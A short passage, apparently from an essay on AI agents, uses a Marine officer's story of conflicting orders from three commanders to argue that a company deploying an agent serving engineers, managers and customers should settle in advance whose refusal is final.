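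Authority can also be unclear. A Marine officer in Afghanistan told Singer that three senior commanders had given him different orders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to take only the road outside it, and the third to only patrol within five miles of his base. After years of service, he was confident enough to risk his career, and he seized the town. An agent that takes instructions from an engineer, a manager and a customer can face the same conflict, so the company should decide beforehand whose refusal is final.
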